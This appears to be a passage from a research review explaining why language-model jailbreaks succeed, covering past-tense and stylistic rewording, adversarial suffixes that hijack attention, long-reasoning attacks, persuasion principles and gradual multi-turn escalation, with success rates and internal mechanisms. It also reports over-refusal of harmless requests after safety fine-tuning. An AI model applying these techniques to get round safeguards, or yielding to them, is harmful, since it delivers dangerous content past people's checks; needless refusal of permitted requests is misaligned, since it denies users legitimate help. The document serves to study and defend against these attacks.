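The past-tense attack is simpler. It turns a request for how to do something into a question about how people did it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with up to 20 attempts per request. They also tried the future tense. These are some of their success rates, with GPT-4 as the judge:

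| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

A single past-tense attempt worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests, so repetition explains only part of the effect. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's rate was 65% instead of 88%.

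Rewording requests in the future tense serves as a partial control because, like the past-tense rewording, it turns commands into questions, which can make a request more general. On GPT-4o, the future tense produced much of the past tense's effect, so the past tense can't be the whole explanation there, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet it produced almost none. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past tense may work better because the training data contains more harmful requests about the future, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent.

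OpenAI's o1 models provide some evidence for the second idea. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests with o1-preview and 84% with o1-mini, though many answers were less specific than an attacker would want. In successful cases, the summaries of the model's reasoning included the possibility that the request was harmful, but the model often answered because the question was historical. The failure is a mistake about the question's meaning as well as a gap in coverage, because people also ask about the history of weapons and crimes for good reasons.

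### Training on past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the attack on the other 50 requests, and measured needless refusals on 100 harmless requests about similar topics:

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
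|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned from only a few hundred examples to refuse past-tense requests it had not seen in training. But the versions that stopped the attack almost completely also refused at least 22% of the harmless requests. The researchers expected more data to improve this trade-off. A further test should include harmless questions about history, since a model could pass the first test by refusing any past-tense question on a sensitive topic.

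Evidence on later models is patchy. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested the attack on three image generators, including Gemini's Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2. A single rewording worked about 34% of the time on average, and repeated attempts with a stronger historical setting raised this to 62%. The paper's abstract, however, gives rates of 67% to 100%. Image services often rely on filters around the generator, so the attack's success may have little to do with refusal training.

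Recent text models resist simple attacks much better than earlier ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the least effective of four types of attack. Even an automated search that adapted its wording succeeded in only 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The study groups its results by type of attack, so they are only indirect evidence about past-tense requests.

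### Opening and closing the gap on purpose

Training that removes a weakness doesn't prove what caused it, because training can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. Creating the weakness deliberately gives better evidence. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for a poem or all asked for a list. Harmful requests in the same style then succeeded much more often. The increase was smaller when the training data also included instructions without that style.

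They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless requests for poems and added 50 safety examples, either in their original mixed styles or reworded as requests for poems. The table gives the change in the success rate of harmful requests for poems, in percentage points:

| Model | No safety examples | Mixed styles | Poem style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
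| Gemma 3 12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Fifty examples in the matching style were enough to prevent the damage, while fifty in other styles prevented only part of it. The models also kept most of what they had learned about writing poems. The method also reduced a weakness that existed before fine-tuning. The success rate of harmful requests that asked for Shakespearean English fell by 50.5 points in Qwen and 34.0 in Llama.

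These results support the idea of a gap in the training examples. The style was very common in those examples, but almost only in harmless requests, whereas attackers say that an unfamiliar style confuses the model. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the instruction data for the Olmo models, where the phrasings that helped attacks were more common than those that didn't. Verse could work the same way, since it is common in pretraining data but models seldom encounter it in requests they should refuse.

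The repair restored refusals with 50 examples and left the ability to follow a style nearly intact, which counts against a deep conflict between the two goals. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful prompts in 11 styles, such as fearful or curious, which raised success rates by up to 57 points across 16 models. Success rates fell significantly when a second model removed the style before the prompt reached its target. The target could evidently refuse many of these requests once they were in plain language.

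It is unclear whether developers can close such gaps in general. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* that there are too many styles to cover one at a time. They hid harmful procedures in 40 science fiction stories and asked models to analyse the plots. The attack worked 71.3% of the time across 26 models and 43% of the time on GPT-5, which had complied with only 10% of the hand-written poems. But the stories already contained the harmful material, so a model could fail by restating it, and the attack added fiction and an analytical task to the change of style. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, report that their safety examples also protected models against styles absent from the training data. If that holds for larger models and for requests written in verse, developers would need a varied sample of styles rather than a complete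 list.

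## Meaningless suffixes and long distractions

An attacker can leave a harmful request in plain words, rather than rewording it as verse or a cipher, and add unrelated material. Attackers say these prompts work by distracting the model. In the interviews by Inie and colleagues, P10 spoke of getting the model to associate the situation with "this other set of priorities", and P13 gave the example of asking the model to translate something. If this explanation is right, the model should attend less to the harmful words during a successful attack, and restoring that attention should make the model refuse again.

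Other interviewees doubted that anyone could explain why some inputs work. P19, who compared prompts to spells, described the activity as "messing around with things you don't understand". P17 had seen odd tokens disrupt a model and expected attackers to switch from English to instructions that "confuse the model in unforeseeable ways". About six months later, researchers published a program that finds such inputs automatically.

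### Suffixes found by search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a short string of tokens, the suffix, after a harmful request. A program repeatedly changes the suffix, using the model's parameters to estimate which changes will help, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The program doesn't select for readability, so the suffix usually looks like gibberish.

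A prefill attack has much the same aim, but the attacker writes the agreeable opening instead of using a suffix to make the model write it.

Zou and colleagues looked for universal suffixes, which work with any request, and some of those they found on open models also worked on closed ones. In the HarmBench comparison by Arditi and colleagues, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen 7B and 34.5% on Llama-2 7B. Universal suffixes did nearly as well on Qwen (73.3%) but worse on Llama (20.0%). *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the suffix search ineffective on both models it studied and used suffixes from an existing collection instead.

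### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied how one such suffix affects activations inside Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests, giving it each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Each time, they measured how closely the activation at the last token before the answer lined up with the refusal direction. It lined up closely both for the requests alone and with the random string. With the suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests.

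To find which parts of the model were responsible, they measured how far each attention head's output extended along the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. With the suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed far less to refusal.

This is close to what P10 described, and the random strings show that irrelevant text alone doesn't have this effect. But the experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, and the researchers did not move the attention back to see whether refusal returned.

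Like a prefill, the suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. Arditi and colleagues noted that their result seemed to conflict with an earlier finding that suffixes hardly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. The later work that separated harmfulness from refusal suggests that both results can be right, because a suffix could suppress the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal.

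### Measuring and blocking the hijacking

Some suffixes work on many more requests than others. To find out why, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the template tokens between the suffix and the answer. At each of these tokens, attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. The researchers calculated a dominance score, which measures how much of the total comes from the suffix. GCG suffixes scored unusually high compared with other kinds of suffix. The researchers also blocked attention between chosen parts of the prompt and copied activations from one run to another. These experiments confirmed that the attack depends on the flow from the suffix to the template tokens.

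Suffixes that hijacked the model's attention more strongly tended to work on more requests. When Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the hijacking, the attacks succeeded less often. This is the best evidence for the distraction explanation, because it shows that the hijacking is a cause of the model's compliance. However, the intervention weakened the suffix's influence rather than strengthening that of the harmful words.

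Attention sinks help explain why a meaningless string attracts so much attention. Models already have these sinks, which are tokens, such as punctuation marks, that receive far more attention from later tokens than their content seems to justify. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) found that tokens in these suffixes tend to become sinks. Amplifying the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, or to nearly four times its earlier rate, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction.

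The view that suffixes work inexplicably therefore hasn't held up well. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared activations just before the answer with and without a suffix, and found that suffixes moved them towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request in cipher. These concept labels may partly describe the answer the model is about to give, and they don't explain how the suffix produces it. Nobody can yet explain why a suffix contains its particular tokens.

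Direct counter-evidence also comes from *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), which found that when the optimized tokens come before the request, attention in most layers stays mainly on the request even though the attack succeeds. This is possibly because tokens placed before the request can change how the model processes it, which a suffix can't do. In that case, the later layers could attend to the request and still receive a weaker signal to refuse. Measuring attention wouldn't reveal this, because it shows where information comes from but not what it contains.

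Attention doesn't fully explain how suffixes fool the separate filters around models either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, found that suffixes fool small safety classifiers by exploiting shortcuts in the classifiers' early MLP neurons.

### Long reasoning before the answer

Models that reason before answering can be distracted by text they write themselves. In a pilot test for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to the reasoning model s1-32B. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer.

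They then built an attack that makes a model work through a long, harmless puzzle before it reaches the harmful request. It succeeded on 94 to 100 of 100 requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Another model kept revising the prompts in response to the target's replies and also worked the request into the puzzle. The success rates therefore reflect repeated attempts and some disguising of the request, as well as long reasoning.

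A test on GPT-5-mini makes the role of length more doubtful. The attack succeeded on 36 of 50 requests at the lowest reasoning setting, 38 at the low setting and 34 at the high one. If long reasoning were essential, the attack should have succeeded much less often at the lowest setting. Zhao, Fu and colleagues point out that the setting may not directly control the length of the visible reasoning, so the result isn't decisive.

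Their measurements on Qwen3-14B better isolate the effect of length. They first found a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method and checked that it affected refusal in this model. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. They then put the same puzzle before every request and cut off the model's reasoning at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For harmful requests, the activation at the last token had a smaller component along the refusal direction as the reasoning grew, especially in the late layers, an effect they call refusal dilution. For harmless requests, the component hardly changed.

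The obvious explanation is arithmetic. A head's attention weights add up to one, so each token's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer. To look for something more specific, Zhao, Fu and colleagues compared the attention on the harmful words with the attention on the puzzle in the same prompt:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention to token $t$, $H$ is the set of harmful tokens and $P$ is the set of puzzle tokens. Suppose the harmful words receive 2% of the attention and the puzzle 4%, a ratio of 0.5. If longer reasoning halves both, the ratio is still 0.5. If it cuts the harmful words' share to 0.5% and the puzzle's to 2%, the ratio falls to 0.25. In Qwen3-14B the ratio fell, mostly in layers 15 to 35, so the model was attending more to the puzzle relative to the harmful request, which simple crowding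 can't explain. The measurements went only up to 4,000 tokens, a small part of the range over which the refusal signal declined.

To test for a cause, they removed six of the heads whose attention moved most clearly away from the request. This weakened the refusal signal more than removing six random heads did, so these heads evidently help produce it. They didn't test whether redirecting the heads to the harmful words after a long stretch of reasoning would restore refusal, as the distraction explanation predicts.

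### A refusal signal that drops at the end

Measurements at the last token can't show whether the refusal signal was weak all along. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at every token, from the start of the prompt through the chain of thought. In several reasoning models with poor safety records, the predicted refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

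The probe learned to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary conversations, so its score probably reflects harm as well as an intention to refuse. Either way, the models still represented the danger while they reasoned.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads whose output suppresses refusal. Switching off the strongest heads, at a cut-off of 3%, brought attack success below 10%. Two of the models, both trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, started with attack success rates of about 32% on JailbreakBench. Further training on only 700 examples, chosen because the drop was largest on them, lowered those rates to 5% and 3%. It would be surprising for so little training to work if the models had never learned to recognize the harm.

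Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, which agrees with the pilot test on s1-32B. But reasoning can also strengthen refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the larger of the two DeepSeek-trained models away from refusing. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning and 70% when they deleted it. Steering reversed 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under it, and the new text alone preserved 48% of that effect after the steering stopped.

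The written reasoning thus partly determines whether the model refuses. A chain of thought about a puzzle may weaken refusal because it never mentions the danger, regardless of how the attention heads behave. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that in models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning can fully determine whether they refuse. A puzzle could have much of its effect in that sentence, thousands of tokens before dilution has any noticeable effect. Comparing long reasoning about a puzzle with equally long reasoning that opens by noting the harm would help to separate the effect of omitting the danger from that of dilution.

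### Captured heads and diluted signals

Suffixes and long reasoning both leave the refusal signal low just before the answer and draw attention away from the request. These similarities are weak evidence for a single mechanism, because we would expect almost any successful jailbreak to leave the refusal signal low at that point.

The differences seem more informative. A suffix relies on a few specially chosen tokens, and the same number of random tokens has no effect. A long chain of thought contains no such tokens, and its effect builds up gradually. Suppressing the influence of a few tokens can therefore stop a suffix but would probably do little against 40,000 tokens of puzzle-solving. The sharp drop at the end of reasoning looks like a third case, because removing the heads responsible for it strengthens refusal, while removing the heads that Zhao, Fu and colleagues identified weakens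 it.

None of these studies compared the attacks in the same model. A direct test would record how each attention head attends when the model refuses a request made without an attack, then impose that pattern during each attack, a few heads at a time. If the same heads restored refusal against both suffixes and long reasoning, the two attacks would share a mechanism.

"Distraction" fairly describes what happens to the attention heads that support refusal, at least when a suffix follows the request. It is misleading as a description of the whole model, because a model that gives a useful answer to a harmful request must still be using the content of that request. The attack interferes with the process that leads from the request to refusal and leaves the process that produces an answer largely intact. P10's "other set of priorities" has less support. A puzzle gives the model another task to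 pursue, but a string of gibberish works without doing so.

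## Persuasion and gradual escalation

Some attackers try to persuade a model as they would a person. P14 wrote as if for a diligent human, looking for problems in the output and then rewriting his directions more clearly. P24 escalated the paper-clip request step by step, and said the model usually gave its most extreme answer only after he "really" asked for more. Inie and colleagues link his method to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one.

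P14's approach only requires a model that follows clear instructions. P24's approach comes closer to a psychological explanation, which combines three claims: that persuasive wording raises compliance, that it does so by lowering the model's estimate of harm, and that something like human psychology is responsible. The first claim could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

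### Forty techniques from social science

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted 40 persuasion techniques into 13 strategies. The techniques include logical appeals, expert endorsement, compliments, time pressure, threats and false promises. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any of these techniques.

The researchers first tested 33,600 rewritten versions of 42 plain requests on standard GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 originals. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm, while threats did poorly. In a second experiment with 50 requests, they tried all 40 techniques up to ten times on each request, stopping at the first success. They succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, and 94% with GPT-3.5. Because each request allowed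 up to 400 attempts, these rates are a poor measure of how persuasive a single message is. Three rounds on two Claude models produced no successes.

Zeng and colleagues compared the rewritten requests only with plain ones, so they can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of other changes in wording. One of their examples appeals to emotion by describing the victims of homemade explosives, but it also asks for only a high-level description of the chemistry, which makes the request milder. The same problem affects their best defence, a model trained to reduce each prompt to its core request, which cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 2%. The summary removes the persuasion, but it also restores the blunt wording that models have learned to refuse.

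They also suggest that all jailbreaks may be a form of persuasion. Their evidence is that a system prompt describing the model as "not easily persuaded" cut the success rate of gibberish suffixes on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%. But the prompt also described the model as knowing right from wrong, which could make it more cautious about any dubious request.

### Matched controls

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used better controls in *Call Me A Jerk*. They tested the seven principles of persuasion developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, on GPT-4o mini. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority condition, for example, the user said that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, had promised the model would help.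 In the control, the user attributed the promise to Jim Smith, "someone who has no knowledge of AI".

They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and version, or 28,000 in all, and another model judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied. The persuasive prompts raised average compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasive | Lidocaine, control | Lidocaine, persuasive |
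|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

The lidocaine controls in this table all ask for the same synthesis and omit or neutralize the persuasive cue, yet compliance ranges from 0.7% to 99.9%. Incidental wording evidently affected this model about as much as any principle of persuasion did. The Jim Smith control may also have lowered compliance, because it is strange to mention a recommendation from someone who knows nothing about AI. A version with no recommendation would show how much of the difference was due to citing Ng.

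When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, for a total of 70,000 conversations, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others varied between analyses.

### Reasoning models in 2026

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Across 126,000 conversations about the synthesis of six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Every principle raised compliance on every model, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 cases.

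| Principle | Example of a control | Persuasive version | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A stranger asks | Marie Curie asks | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The request alone | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user mentions earlier discussions | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user supplies a photo of some notes | The user has written the notes by hand | 24% | 31% |
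| Scarcity | A request to a synthesis service | The service is about to restart | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Courses often discuss the synthesis | Students also often look for different approaches | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A stranger asks | The model's sister asks | 23% | 45% |

Some of these pairs are very well matched. Handwritten notes don't obviously make a chemistry question safer to answer than photographed ones do, so the seven-point difference is good evidence that a social cue can matter by itself.

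The commitment principle had the largest effect but the weakest control. Its persuasive version includes an earlier exchange in which the model explains a related synthesis, while the control has no earlier exchange. The model may therefore be continuing a pattern, as in many-shot jailbreaking, rather than honouring a commitment. One fairer control would include an equally long answer to an unrelated question, and another would attribute the chemistry answer to someone else. The average effect is about 16 points across all seven principles and about 12 without commitment.

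The authority and unity prompts also cast the model as a chemistry student in a short scene. If the model answers Marie Curie more readily than a stranger, it might be predicting what the student would do, so the effect could be partly due to role-play.

The models could still be persuaded when they reasoned, though they sometimes named the tactic. In one reasoning trace from the liking condition, the model wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Their results therefore concern borderline requests and don't show that flattery or a famous name can overcome a refusal that a model gives every time. All three models are also the smaller, cheaper ones in their families.

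### Escalation and the model's own replies

Multi-turn attacks, much like the commitment prompts, build on the model's earlier answers. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced the best-known one, Crescendo. The attacker starts with a harmless question, then refers back to the model's replies and asks for a little more each time. The intuition given in the paper is that the model eventually produces enough related content to override its safety training.

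Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked at what happens inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct during such a conversation. They also studied a version of the model with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains the model's activations. If $h$ is the original model's activation on a harmful exchange and $h'$ is the retrained model's, the training minimizes

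$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)$$

The loss reaches zero when the two activations are at right angles. The retrained model then can't continue the harmful answer as the original would, and either refuses or produces gibberish. A second term keeps its activations on harmless exchanges unchanged.

An automated attacker that could take up to ten turns and go back to rephrase up to ten times succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the defended one. The developers of circuit breakers had earlier found that single-turn attacks not used to train the defence succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

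To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues took five successful conversations that they had conducted by hand. They kept the model's final, harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. A probe trained on single exchanges, half of them harmful, classified each token of the final answer. The share of tokens that it classified as harmful is

$$H(k) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} c\big(h_t^{(k)}\big)$$

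where $T$ is the set of tokens in the final answer, $h_t^{(k)}$ is the activation at token $t$ when the model sees the last $k$ exchanges, and $c$ is 1 if the probe classifies that activation as harmful and 0 if not. The words being classified are the same for every $k$, so only the context can change the result.

In both models, $H$ tended to fall as $k$ grew. In four of the five conversations, it dropped sharply as soon as the input included one exchange before the last. $H$ rose again when a blunt statement of the attacker's goal replaced the history. So by the end of a Crescendo conversation, the model represents its own harmful answer much as it represents harmless text.

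This would explain why circuit breakers fail here. Their training changes the activations for harmful single exchanges and preserves those for harmless ones. If a long conversation makes the activations for a harmful answer resemble those for harmless ones, the defence is unlikely to interfere. Developers would need to add escalating conversations to the training data, along with harmless conversations on similar subjects so that the model doesn't learn to treat every long discussion as harmful.

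However, the probe was trained only on single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be detecting something other than harm. It might classify an answer late in a conversation as harmless simply because the answer continues an established topic. Placing the same harmful answer after an equally long conversation about something unrelated would help test this. The researchers also didn't change the activations to see whether a stronger harm signal would make the model refuse again, so the fall in $H$ could accompany the attack's success without causing it.

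### Does it matter who gave the earlier answers?

In people, commitment depends on having made the earlier choice oneself. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the assistant's role tags and put the whole history, including the model's replies, into a single user message, so the replies were no longer marked as the model's own. The probe's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked.

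If the attack worked because the model stays consistent with its own earlier replies, moving those replies into the user's turn should have weakened it. The test isn't decisive, though, because Llama may still have treated the replies as its own. Ye and colleagues found with their role probes that models often identify a speaker by style even when the tags are wrong. Rewriting the replies in a user's style would make the test stricter.

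Bullwinkel and colleagues also stopped the final answer from attending to the earlier replies. In some conversations this moved the final answer closer to what the probe classifies as harmful. In others it changed little, probably because the user's questions accounted for most of the attack's effect. Each of those questions is mild on its own. Much of Crescendo's effect may therefore come from never stating the harmful goal, which is closer to disguise than to persuasion.

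### Whether persuasion hides the harm

The Crescendo results support the second claim, that the model's estimate of harm falls, at least for gradual escalation. Evidence on single persuasive messages points against it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the model's own harmfulness signal. They report that it matches or beats Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. They also report that it is especially good at catching persuasion jailbreaks, which it couldn't be if persuasive wording usually erased the signal.

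The signal could still be weaker than for a plain request but strong enough for the detector. Chua and colleagues found that one attack based on semantic rewriting lowers the harmfulness signal at the prompt, although harm becomes detectable again during the answer. Matched pairs like those in the 2026 persuasion experiment would show more clearly whether persuasion weakens the signal. If Marie Curie's name raises compliance while the harmfulness signal at the end of the question stays the same, the name must affect something other than the estimate of harm.

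A lower estimate would sometimes be correct. If students commonly discuss a synthesis, asking about it is probably more ordinary, and a model should take that into account. The social proof prompts may have worked partly by making the request look more legitimate.

The most detailed work on persuasion inside models tests factual questions rather than refusals. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave four open models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, then added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In Llama-3 8B, much of the effect passed through a single attention head in layer 17. Copying that head's output from the run without the passage into the run with it raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. Copying only the head's attention pattern raised it by 42.

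The head copies whichever option it attends to, and heads in earlier layers direct its attention based on keywords in the passage, so it seems to do no reasoning about the argument. When Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer with an indirect description, Llama's error rate fell from 47% to 34%, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 54% to 27%. Part of the apparent persuasion therefore came from mentioning an answer by name.

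They then tested the same heads on questions where the added text supplied real evidence and the model was right to change its answer. Llama's head again had the largest effect of all 1,024. Persuasion in this setting works through the ordinary process by which context influences an answer, with no sign of a separate mechanism for rhetoric. Refusing a request doesn't involve choosing among four listed options, as these questions did, so the same heads may play no part in jailbreaks.

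Another small study suggests that the quality of an argument matters less than its confident tone. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B attended more to phrases such as "makes perfect sense" than to the reasoning around them. Hiding the words that stated the conclusion, but leaving the reasoning, undid the persuasion. This is a case study, and removing an argument's conclusion would probably make it less persuasive to people too. But the result is consistent with the finding by Ye and colleagues that absurd justifications in forged reasoning worked almost as well as plausible ones.

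### Human psychology or imitation of human text

People respond to titles, praise and group membership without weighing any argument, so weak arguments don't by themselves rule out a psychological explanation. Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models act as if they were human, but they don't claim that a model feels flattered or obliged. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Meincke says models "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience".

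The group considers imitation the most plausible explanation. Training text contains many passages in which people defer to experts, return favours and help members of their own group, so a model learns that compliance tends to follow such cues. Human raters may then strengthen the habit by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. For each principle, *Call Me A Jerk* proposes a pattern of this kind, such as praise followed by a request and then agreement. Zeng and colleagues also suspect that the behaviour comes from training text.

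Imitation is the simpler account because it needs only next-token prediction and the training that follows it. It also fits some results that are hard to explain by a close analogy with people. The effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments, and small changes to the controls took the model from almost never complying to almost always complying. A slightly different opening sentence would be unlikely to change a person's answers that much, but it might well do so for a model that has learned associations between phrases and replies.

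None of these studies directly tested whether models imitate how people in their training text respond to persuasion. Zeng and colleagues note that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web text, but this count mostly reflects writing about persuasion, not examples of people responding to it. Researchers could search the public training data of a model such as Olmo for each kind of appeal, and check whether the appeals that most often precede agreement in the text also affect the model most. They could also train copies of a small model on added stories in which people turn down flatterers and obey strangers. If flattery then made the copies refuse more often, that would mean the effect depends on how people behave in the training text.

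## Refusal as a thin layer added in training

The remaining explanation is the "ethics layer" that one interviewee described to Inie and colleagues. If safety is such a layer, training leaves the model underneath unchanged, and a jailbreak only has to get past the layer.

Refusal can be a thin layer in several ways. Training might change only the first few words of an answer, work through only a few directions in the activations, or be easy to undo. A model could have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, refusal that depends on many directions could still disappear after a little further training.

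### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. The paper compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

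They then started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", which reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. These models had no separate safety training, but they had been trained on enough text to predict how a refusal usually continues. Developers could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the probability of its first few words.

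To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions at each position $k$ of harmful answers written in advance. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

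Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose only two continuations are possible, refusing and helping. If the chat model gives refusal a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.65. If both give it the same probability, the divergence is 0. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have, which helps explain why prefill attacks work.

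Qi and colleagues attribute the thinness of refusal to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start by giving harmful instructions and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces the harmful openings that the scorer would penalize. Two later papers add a mathematical reason. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a refusal's opening makes the rest so predictable that training on the rest barely changes the parameters. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction.

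A model that no longer refuses may still detect harm in its own answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at these tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, even though the model had not stopped writing the harmful ones, and the difference was clearer in longer answers. Activations at the words the model had just written gave a much weaker signal.

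Refusal also depends on more than the opening. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) examined a Qwen coding model after harmful fine-tuning and found that it sometimes went on to give harmful content even when it was very likely to open with a refusal. The shortcut depends on the model continuing a refusal in the usual way, and further training can change that. "A few tokens deep" therefore accurately describes where safety training had most of its effect in the chat models of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't cover everything that refusal depends on.

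### Refusal before safety training

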